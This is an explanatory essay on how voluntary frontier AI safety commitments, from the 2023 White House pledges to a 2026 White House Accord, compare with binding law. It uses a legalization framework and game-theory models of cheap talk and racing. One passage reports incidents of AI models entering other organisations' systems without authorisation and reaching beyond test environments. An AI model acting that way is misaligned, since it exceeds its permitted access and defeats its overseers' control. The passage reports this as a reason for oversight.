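# When voluntary frontier AI safety commitments become binding law

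## What AI companies have promised and what would make it binding

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, the companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, have made a series of public promises to test them for dangerous abilities, publish what they find, guard the models against theft and, in the extreme case, not build or release a model at all. Nearly all of these promises are voluntary commitments, which means a company faces no legal penalty for breaking them.

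Lawyers place such norms on a scale from soft law to hard law. Soft law consists of written norms that are meant to guide conduct but bind weakly, because the parties owe no legal duty, the wording is loose, or no outside body has authority to apply them. Hard law consists of precise, legally binding rules that a court or agency can interpret and enforce. Hardening is the process by which a voluntary commitment gains legal force.

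A restaurant owner who puts up a sign promising to keep the fish cold has made a voluntary commitment. If the fish turns out warm, customers can complain or eat elsewhere, but no inspector will fine the owner for breaking the promise. If the local restaurant association then writes a code advising its members to store fish at a low temperature, that code is soft law. The promise hardens into binding law when the city council orders every restaurant to keep fish at or below five degrees, sends inspectors and fines offenders. The council might copy the association's code, tighten it, or ignore it and write something else. A legislature considering AI companies' promises has the same choices.

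### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from seven companies. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, list them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises:

1. to "red-team" models, which means attacking them on purpose to find their weaknesses, with staff and outside experts, for biological, chemical, cyber and societal risks among others;
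2. to work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and with governments;
3. to invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever holds them to run it;
4. to reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. to develop watermarks or similar means of showing that sound and images come from AI;
6. to publish reports on what new models can and cannot do, including the safety tests behind them;
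7. to prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. to develop frontier systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Outsiders can check some of these promises, such as whether a company published a report with a new model, but few can tell whether it "prioritised" a line of research. A company would probably pursue the eighth promise for commercial reasons anyway. The promises are also narrow in scope. Those about particular models cover only generative models more powerful overall than any on the market in mid-2023, which excludes GPT-4 and Claude 2, the leading systems that summer. The watermarking promise covers only systems that a company introduces after it has developed its watermark, and the text sets no deadline for developing one.

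Ee and O'Brien noticed further gaps. The watermarking promise leaves out AI-written text. The companies promised to release model weights only when they intended to, but didn't say how they would decide. Nothing in the document says a company would hold a model back after a bad red-teaming result, though most readers would assume so. The companies moved quickly on information sharing. Within five days, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, though the other three signatories were not among its founders.

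Eight more companies (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability) joined in September 2023, bringing the total to fifteen. The White House described the promises as "an important bridge to government action" in its announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The 2023 text sets no penalty for a breach and makes no one responsible for detecting one. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, so the signatories themselves treated the promises as a placeholder for law. Lawyers at the firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), expected enforceable rules to take time and saw the commitments as "some measure of accountability"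 until then. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called them a valuable first step in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), but one that "must lead towards future binding regulations".

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The next large set of promises came out of the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and companies that followed an earlier one at Bletchley Park in Britain. On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy of the text in the policy database AGORA, lists all seven of the first White House signatories, two from the second round (IBM and Cohere) and seven newcomers: xAI, Mistral AI of France,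 Samsung Electronics and Naver of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia signed later.

The signatories adopted the eight White House promises almost word for word as current best practice. So the promises spread from a mostly American group of companies to a more international one, but they gained no legal force.

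The Seoul commitments added a promise by each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a company's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Each framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable unless the company reduces them. It would also explain how the company chose those thresholds, how it would keep risks below them, and what it would do if a model reached one. In the strongest sentence of the Seoul commitments, each company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

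How much this promise restricts a company depends on the thresholds, which each company sets for itself. The text calls for "input from trusted actors", including the company's home government "as appropriate", but gives no outsider a veto. Companies may define thresholds by what a model can do, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. A company could therefore technically keep the promise by setting thresholds that its models are unlikely to reach. It may also revise its approach later if it explains the change publicly.

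As with the White House commitments, a breach has no stated consequence. The companies must tell the public how they carry out their promises, but they may withhold sensitive commercial information if disclosing it would do disproportionate harm, and they need only explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking them. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* described the pledge as full of caveats and cited researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They compared AI with medicines, where companies must meet a regulator's standards and the regulator decides whether a product reaches the market. In their view, testing is meaningless unless someone has the power to block a release. For *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry about mandatory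 rules, and the ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

Most safety frameworks rest on if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and the company delays the model if they are not. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through the example of a model whose advice could give a malicious person with no special training a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The company may offer such a model only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined user from extracting that advice, and it must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. A company that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep a copy, and would probably have to pause development before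 the model became that capable.

This kind of commitment is attractive because people can accept it without agreeing on when, or whether, AI models will become dangerous. The protections take effect when dangerous models arrive, even if that is next year, and until then the commitment requires little more than some tests.

Testing is the difficult part, because nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would give novices a model and a laboratory and see whether they produced a weapon. Testers instead use substitutes such as laboratory tasks with a harmless organism or, far more often, question sets in biology and chemistry. A poor score on an easy test is good evidence that the model is still some way from the dangerous capability, but a high score is much less conclusive, since the model may have memorised similar questions or may fail at the practical steps. Testers can also miss an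 ability that better prompting would bring out. The Carnegie Endowment therefore suggests a buffer, with protections starting when tests show that the model is getting close to the capability. The company again decides how wide to make the buffer.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has compared the frameworks companies have published. The December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) covers twelve, beginning with the policy Anthropic issued in September 2023, before Seoul. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. The frameworks from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI lack conditions for halting development, although all four companies had signed the Seoul sentence that covers development as well as deployment.

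Companies that worry about the same danger set different thresholds for it. The table shows how five of them described one threshold for biological, chemical or related weapons at the time of METR's comparison.

| Company and level | Whom the model would help | What the help would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, "CBRN-3" | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining such a weapon, and deploying it |
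| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with basic relevant training | Creating a known threat, with meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered |
| Google DeepMind, "uplift level 1" | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale, against a baseline without generative AI |
| Microsoft, "High" | Experts, or people of medium skill | A novel threat for experts, a known one for the less skilled |
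| Meta, "Outcome 1" | Actors of low or moderate skill | The spread of known weapons of medium impact |

OpenAI's capability thresholds compare a model with the tools available in a particular year, while Google DeepMind's compare it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's wording specifies the user's education, and Google DeepMind's specifies the user's resources. The same model could plausibly meet one company's threshold but not another's, and there is no common authority to decide which threshold is right. Some frameworks hardly overlap. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and has no capability thresholds of this type.

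In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's framework. The version of the framework that METR examined requires safeguards for a model at that level even during development. OpenAI announced stronger monitoring and security, but it was also rewriting the framework itself, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The commitment did prompt action, but OpenAI kept control of both the threshold and the response it required.

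That control makes a framework voluntary. Anthropic (2023) calls its own Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, and three successive versions of the policy took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. The company also has a procedure that lets staff report that it has broken the policy and protects them from retaliation. Such a procedure can reveal a breach, but imposing consequences from outside the company takes a law such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

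### The Paris Call of 2026

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The published lists of signatories differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs) and four civil society groups, and notes that the declaration remains open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign,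 though the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

Policymakers, researchers and developers promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and to share information about serious incidents. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promised to build fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. That promise is more concrete than most in the Seoul text. Developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

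Developers "commit" to disclosure and shutdown mechanisms, but they only "acknowledge" the danger that others will remove safeguards from openly available models. They also only "recognize" the importance of internal monitoring and of reporting lines that protect their own researchers.

One passage, worded like hard law, commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. The declaration creates no standards itself, so a company has nothing to comply with in a country that has none. It also sets no penalty for a breach. Stanciuc noted the absence of shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth. The signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, do agree on the need for "a clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory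 framework", but they don't call for any particular rule.

### From promise to law

There are reasons to expect promises like these to become binding. The companies that signed the White House commitments anticipated regulation in the text. The Carnegie Endowment argued that voluntary if-then commitments let companies try out a rule, find what works and build agreement around it, and that a regulator could later enforce a rule of the same form.

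Ee and O'Brien were less sure, writing in 2023 that the commitments might either provide a basis for regulation or block it. They doubted how much force the commitments would have without legislation. A legislature that believes companies are already handling the problem may see no reason to act, and some companies may make promises in order to prevent legislation.

A legislature that wanted to make the strongest Seoul commitment binding would have to settle several matters that companies now decide for themselves. Someone outside the company would have to set the threshold, or at least approve it, and outside testers would need enough access to check whether a model had crossed it. An agency or court would need the power to order a halt and to punish a company that carried on. Each of these changes would take a decision away from a company whose competitors may not face the same restraint.

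## Four measures of how binding a commitment is

How firmly a rule binds is separate from how much it requires. In Seoul, companies promised to stop developing any model whose risks they could not contain. That promise requires more than many statutes do, but no court can enforce it. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) introduced a way to measure how firmly a rule binds.

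"The Concept of Legalization" deals mainly with agreements between states, but its definitions also cover "other actors", and its model of hard law is a domestic one, an American statute that caps emissions of a pollutant. The statute scores high on obligation because residents have a legal duty to obey it, on precision because the cap leaves little doubt about what they must do, and on delegation because agencies and courts can interpret and enforce it. Each of these three measures is a matter of degree, and each can be high while the others are low.

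The scheme excludes how demanding a rule is, because a non-binding declaration can use the same words as a treaty. It also excludes whether the parties comply, because otherwise researchers could not ask whether legal force improves compliance.

### Obligation

Obligation is the degree to which a commitment legally binds a party. A state that breaks a treaty and injures another state owes reparation, even if it didn't mean to break the treaty, and it cannot use its own laws as an excuse. It also has to defend its conduct using the treaty's text and purpose, because its own interests are no longer a legitimate defense. A state that ignores a non-binding declaration may face criticism and political reprisals, but no legal claim.

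Abbott and colleagues list six levels of obligation. From high to low, with examples drawn mostly from their article, they are:

1. an unconditional duty in language that shows an intent to be legally bound, such as the treaty rule that an embassy's archives are inviolable at any time and in any place;
2. a "political treaty", which is binding in form although states expect one another to drop it if circumstances change;
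3. a duty with reservations, conditions or escape clauses, such as the clause in most arms control agreements that lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests;
4. a duty only to try, such as the duty of members of the International Monetary Fund to "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies;
5. recommendations and guidelines, or norms from a body with no power to make law;
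6. an explicit statement that the parties do not intend to be legally bound, such as the one in the title of the 1992 principles on forests.

### Precision

Precision is how exactly a commitment says what must be done, by whom and by when. The most precise rules leave only narrow questions of interpretation. Rules at the next level leave substantial but limited questions, and those at the level below leave broad discretion. General standards, which mean something only in a particular situation, are less precise still. The least precise wording is so loose that nobody can tell whether a party has complied. For example, a labour agreement attached to the North American trade treaty of the 1990s required governments to "provide for high labor standards".

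"Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is a precise rule, in which a legislature decides in advance what is unacceptable. "Do not drive recklessly" is a general standard, which a court applies afterwards to the facts of the case. The vaguer wording works because courts apply it. Without them, each driver would decide what counts as reckless. An AI company that has promised to keep risks below a threshold of its own choosing is in roughly that position.

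A vague rule can be stricter than a precise one. People who normally drive at 50 miles per hour might slow down for a sign saying "drive slowly" but not for one setting a limit of 55.

### Delegation

Delegation is authority given to a third party to interpret, apply or enforce a commitment. The scheme has two separate scales for it, one for settling disputes and one for making and implementing rules. The table lists both from high to low, but entries in the same row are not equivalent.

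| Settling disputes | Making and applying rules |
|---|---|
| Courts with general jurisdiction, binding decisions and direct access for private parties | Binding regulations with central enforcement |
| Courts with limited jurisdiction, access or authority | Binding regulations that need a party's consent or allow it to opt out |
| Binding arbitration | Binding internal policies, and approval for members to punish violators themselves |
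| Non-binding arbitration | Standards that help parties coordinate |
| Conciliation and mediation | Draft treaties; monitoring with publicity |
| Institutionalised bargaining | Recommendations; confidential monitoring |
| Purely political bargaining | Statements of norms |
| | A forum for negotiations |

Delegation can make up for a lack of precision. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade" without listing them, and courts have supplied the detail case by case.

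### From hard law to no law

If obligation, delegation and precision are each rated high or low, there are eight combinations. Abbott and colleagues rank these roughly from hardest to softest, giving obligation the most weight and precision the least.

| Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property |
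| High | Low | High | The original European competition rules |
| High | High | Low | US–Soviet arms control treaties |
| Low | High | Moderate | Agenda 21, the UN's 1992 programme on environment and development |
| High | Low | Low | The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer |
| Low | Low | Moderate | The World Bank |
| Low | High | Low | The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security and cooperation in Europe |
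| Low | Low | Low | The Group of Seven; the balance of power |

The table's order is only a guide. It ranks a precise agreement without legal force below a vague one that a weak agency administers, although the precise agreement may well be closer to law. Two entries are "moderate" because parties almost never give a court authority over promises they have no legal duty to keep. The agencies in those rows administer programmes and do not judge disputes.

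An agreement can also move up the table, a change called hardening. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was an explicit statement of aspirations. A later covenant on civil and political rights raised all three measures by turning many of those aspirations into legal duties, spelling them out and setting up modest institutions to apply them.

### Monitoring as a fourth measure

Monitoring is how others find out whether a commitment is being kept. Abbott and colleagues class it as a weak form of delegation, in the lower half of their scale for making and applying rules. That is reasonable if an international agency does the monitoring. But parties can also monitor each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under arms control treaties that gave no significant authority to a third party. Journalists and employees can also expose a broken commitment without being delegated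 any authority.

A regulator can also have authority without information. The city council's rule about cold fish scores high on obligation, precision and delegation, but it will do little if inspectors never open the fridge. This problem matters more for AI, because much of what companies have promised concerns models that nobody outside the company can see. The public learned about Astra's possible cyber abilities from OpenAI itself, and an agency with the power to halt development would need some other way to find out. Monitoring therefore gets its own score here.

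Monitoring can also create pressure where there is no enforcer. Abbott and colleagues note that when international organisations publish information about whether states follow the rules, they impose an implicit sanction on states that want others to trust them.

### Why parties choose softer forms

Hard law makes promises more credible, but it has drawbacks that softer forms reduce, so a soft commitment is not always a failed attempt at a hard one. Abbott and colleagues do not hold that more legal force is always better, and two of them, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, developed the case for soft law in a companion article in 2000.

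Negotiators who expect a court to hold them to every word will spend longer on the wording. A declaration is quicker to agree on, and parties can lower whichever of the three measures is causing trouble and leave the others high.

Binding agreements also have what Abbott and Snidal call sovereignty costs. A state that accepts a court's authority gives up some control over its decisions, including ones it cannot yet foresee. A company faces a similar loss of control if an outsider can decide when it may train or release a model.

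Uncertainty is another reason to choose a softer commitment. When nobody knows how a problem will develop, a precise and binding rule may turn out badly for everyone. A softer commitment lets the parties learn and adjust, although a hard agreement can do some of this too if it has a renegotiation clause. Finally, softness makes compromise easier between parties with different interests or amounts of power, because those who want a strong rule get something now while those who fear one keep some freedom.

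The argument from uncertainty fits frontier AI well. Companies still disagree about where to set the threshold for help with biological weapons, and a statute that set one in 2023 would probably need rewriting by now. The argument from cost fits less well. States that sign a weak treaty usually bear much of the damage if it fails, so they have a reason to weigh that damage against the savings. But much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who are not party to the companies' commitments.

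Soft agreements can also grow in importance. The signatories of the Helsinki Final Act made clear that it was not legally binding, but it came to matter more than American negotiators had expected.

### What the scheme leaves out

In *Alternatives to "Legalization"* (2001), Martha Finnemore and Stephen Toope objected that the scheme takes too narrow a view of law. They see law as part of a society's practices, beliefs and traditions. On this view, people feel obliged to follow a rule when they regard it as legitimate, which depends on how it was made, whether they helped make it and whether it fits what they already do. Customary law fits the scheme poorly because states treat it as binding even though it grows out of practice and may have no precise text or court.

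The objection has some merit for AI. If every leading company tested its models for dangerous abilities before release, and engineers came to see skipping the tests as professional misconduct, the practice might constrain a company more than a vague statute would, even though the three scores would not change.

Abbott and colleagues had given much of their answer in the original article. They offered a working definition for research, not a theory of what law is, and accepted that parties keep rules for many reasons besides legal status, including reputation and the hope that others will do the same. They kept the definition narrow so that they could study the effects of legal form separately. The same reasoning applies to legitimacy, because a researcher who builds it into the definition can no longer test whether legitimate rules work better. The narrow scheme is more useful for determining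 when a promise becomes law, but it is a poor guide to whether a company will keep its promise in the meantime.

### Scoring the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Here "super intelligence" refers to AI in general, as *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains, although the term often means AI far beyond human ability. Trump signed an order the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

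The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company, which reports name differently. Mascellino (2026) calls it xAI in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Tom's Hardware calls it SpaceXAI in *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, and later coverage calls it SpaceX. Musk signed once, so all three names refer to the same signatory.

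The Accord is about a page long, plus signatures. Under it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should implement four layers of controls and audits:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
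2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Recent incidents prompted the passage on hacking. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

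**Obligation** is low. The Accord uses "should", the language of a recommendation. Its signatories did commit themselves to the four layers, but it creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", which puts it on the fifth of the six levels of obligation, close to the sixth. The Accord also states that it may make sense over time to codify the steps in laws or regulations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls this reference vague. It is also weaker than its counterpart in the 2023 White House commitments, because the 2023 signatories expected regulation to replace their promises, while the 2026 text treats regulation as something that may never be needed. Opponents blocked an AI bill in the Senate on the day of the signing.

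**Precision** is low to moderate. An outsider with access could check whether a company has an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee. Judging whether the company's controls are good enough would be much harder, because the Accord contains no thresholds, required tests or rule on how often audits take place. The September version also had no deadlines.

**Delegation** is low. Under the Accord, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and no court or agency has authority to interpret the Accord or act on a breach. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but he gave none of them a role in enforcing the Accord. The external auditor is a third party, but it can only assess, not order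 changes. The board committee can insist on changes, but it belongs to the company. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This makes the Accord a forum for negotiations, the lowest level on the scheme's scale for making rules.

**Monitoring** is moderate on paper. Three of the Accord's four layers consist of people checking other people's work, whereas the 2023 commitments made no one responsible for detecting a breach. But the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the layers requires anyone to report the findings to the government or the public. Even if auditors paid by the company can be trusted, this resembles the confidential monitoring near the bottom of the scheme's scale.

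### Reactions to the design

The chief executives of two signatories, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, called the Accord a start. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as an achievement in itself, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center as saying that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the risks.

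Two Washington think tanks published opposing assessments of the Accord. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, published by the Brookings Institution, Wheeler (2026) criticised it for leaving companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path toward a standard of self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but warned that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

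Both describe the same low score on delegation but disagree about whether it is a fault. Abbott and Snidal's argument about uncertainty partly supports Cato's side, since companies may learn which controls work before a legislature writes them into law. But they can learn this only if someone collects and compares the results, and the Accord leaves that to the companies' own meetings.

### The December deadlines

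Soon after the signing, Trump announced a government task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. After a meeting between the task force and the six companies, the White House published a set of deadlines on 3 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

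- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The deadlines change some of the scores.

| Measure | 29 September 2026 | After 3 December 2026 |
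|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Low: "should", "morally binding", no penalty | Low: the pledges remain voluntary |
| Precision | Low to moderate: four layers, no dates | Moderate: five dated steps, but no required content for the standards |
| Delegation | Low: no outside body can interpret or enforce | Low: the task force obtained the dates but has no stated power to enforce them |
| Monitoring | Moderate on paper: internal and external checks that report to the board | Slightly higher: the public can see whether a roadmap appears on time |

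"Hire an external auditor by 31 December" leaves little to interpret, unlike anything in the September text. The January steps are looser. Each company sets its own "minimum internal standards", so Wheeler's criticism still applies. Companies commit only to aim to hold a board meeting, so a company could keep its word even if the meeting never took place. The list also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet every deadline on it without anyone having completed an audit of its models.

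The Accord began in the bottom row of the scheme's table, with the Group of Seven. The new dates, read generously, move it up one row, beside the Helsinki Final Act. It would need a legal duty to move much higher, and the task force and the companies cannot create one by agreeing on more dates.

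## When a promise without a penalty changes behaviour

The White House Accord and the pledges before it set no penalty, but a company may still have reasons to keep its word. It may want its rivals to hold back too, hope to avoid a law, or risk losing staff and customers if people catch it cheating. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, helps to work out when these reasons are strong enough to make a company keep its promise.

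### What cheap talk can tell

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) describes it as conversation that is "unmediated, non-binding, and payoff-irrelevant". It can still be informative if the speaker and listener want similar things.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model, in which a well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. Suppose a company knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the regulator knows only that every level is equally likely. The regulator wants safeguards exactly as strict as the danger warrants, while the company always wants them 0.1 looser. Exact reports cannot work, because if the regulator believed them, a company whose model had a danger level of 0.6 would report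 0.5.

A rough report can work. The company says "lower" for any level under 0.7 and "higher" for any level above it, and the regulator sets the safeguards at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.35 or 0.85. A company at 0.8 wants safeguards at 0.7, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it truthfully says "higher".

Messages become vaguer as the two sides' interests diverge. In this example, a company that wants safeguards looser by 0.25 or more can say nothing believable. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender with the same interests as the receiver can reveal everything, while talk between parties with directly opposed interests is worthless.

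Bad news is also easier to believe than good news. A report of "higher" danger narrows it to the top 30% of the scale, compared with the bottom 70% for "lower". OpenAI's warning that Astra might reach its own "Critical" threshold was informative for a similar reason, although a company may also like to advertise its models' capabilities.

### A game between two developers

A safety pledge is a statement about what a company will do later, so its value depends on whether the company will want to keep it. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

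| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each developer does better by going fast whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So both go fast and get 1 each, although they could have had 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Wildeford describes AI companies' position in the same terms in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the related argument that when one company weakens its safety standards, the others have a market incentive to follow.

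If both developers announce that they will be careful, the payoffs stay the same, because they give up nothing by announcing it and nobody punishes a breach. Even a developer that fully believes its rival's promise does better by breaking its own.

A penalty can change the outcome. Let f be the size of the penalty and q the chance that someone discovers the breach. Going fast brings exactly 1 more than being careful, whatever the rival does, so the penalty works only if q times f exceeds 1. With a fine of 4, the expected penalty is 0.8 if inspectors catch one breach in five, which is too low, and 1.2 if they catch three in ten, which is enough. Doubling the chance of discovery raises the expected penalty as much as doubling the fine does, and a fine of any size fails if nobody can detect the breach.

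Developers can also punish each other if they play the game repeatedly. Suppose both start careful, and both go fast forever after any breach. Let d be the discount factor, which is the value today of one point in the next round. A developer that stays careful gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − d). One that breaks its promise gets 4 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both totals by (1 − d) shows that staying careful is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 3d, or d ≥ 1/3. So two developers can remain careful without an outside enforcer if they value next round's points at least a third as much as this round's.

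This result depends on the rival discovering a breach quickly and on the breach bringing only a modest gain. If a breach stays hidden for a second round, the discount factor must be at least 0.58. If going fast against a careful rival brings a payoff of 10 instead of 4, the discount factor must be at least 7/9. If a lead in one round decides the whole race, the rival has no later round in which to respond.

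### When talk alone can help

Suppose instead that going fast against a careful rival brings only 2, perhaps because the winner would suffer badly from an accident. A developer now prefers to be careful if its rival is careful, since 3 is more than 2, but still prefers to go fast if its rival goes fast, since 1 is more than 0. The outcome is therefore stable whether both are careful or both go fast, and each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If p is the chance that the rival will be careful, being careful is worth 3p and going fast is worth 2p + (1 − p), so a developer does better by being careful when p is above one half.

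An announcement with no penalty attached can raise each developer's estimate of the chance that the other will keep its promise from, say, 40% to 60%, and then both want to keep their own. The announcement helps by giving both sides an outcome to coordinate on. It doesn't prove good intentions, because a developer that planned to go fast would make the same announcement. That developer would also prefer a careful rival, since its payoff would be 2 instead of 1.

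Whether a promise changes behaviour therefore depends largely on whether frontier AI is more like the game with the 4 or the game with the 2. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a richer version of this problem, in which two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race if that chance is low, but if it is high, self-interest alone leads the firm in front to wait for safety to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can persist, and an announcement seems most likely to matter. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

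Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about voluntary restraint. In Gan's model, three companies compete during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that speeds up improves its own chance of winning the market but bears only part of the danger it adds. When the companies race, the period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule bound them all to the pace that served their joint interests, it would last 69 months and the chance would be about 4%.

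Those figures come from an illustrative scenario, and the 75% is an assumption that Gan took from it. The comparison between policies is more useful than the numbers. When one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost. Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord. Audits can reduce the danger by increasing safety work, but the Accord sets no limit on speed, so each company gains as much from going faster as it did before.

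### Signals that cost something

A promise becomes more believable if the person making it would lose something by breaking it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways state leaders can make their signals believable. A leader ties hands by creating a penalty that applies only if they later back down, such as anger among voters who heard the promise. A leader sinks costs by spending money at the start that can't be recovered, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon noted that the logic against bluffing doesn't seem to hold in every real case.

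An AI company makes it harder for itself to release a model early if it publicly promises to wait until outside testers have published their results, because customers and employees can see a breach and leave. In the two-developer game, this loss has the same effect as a penalty, so it must be greater than 1 to deter a breach. The promise must also be precise enough for outsiders to recognise a breach.

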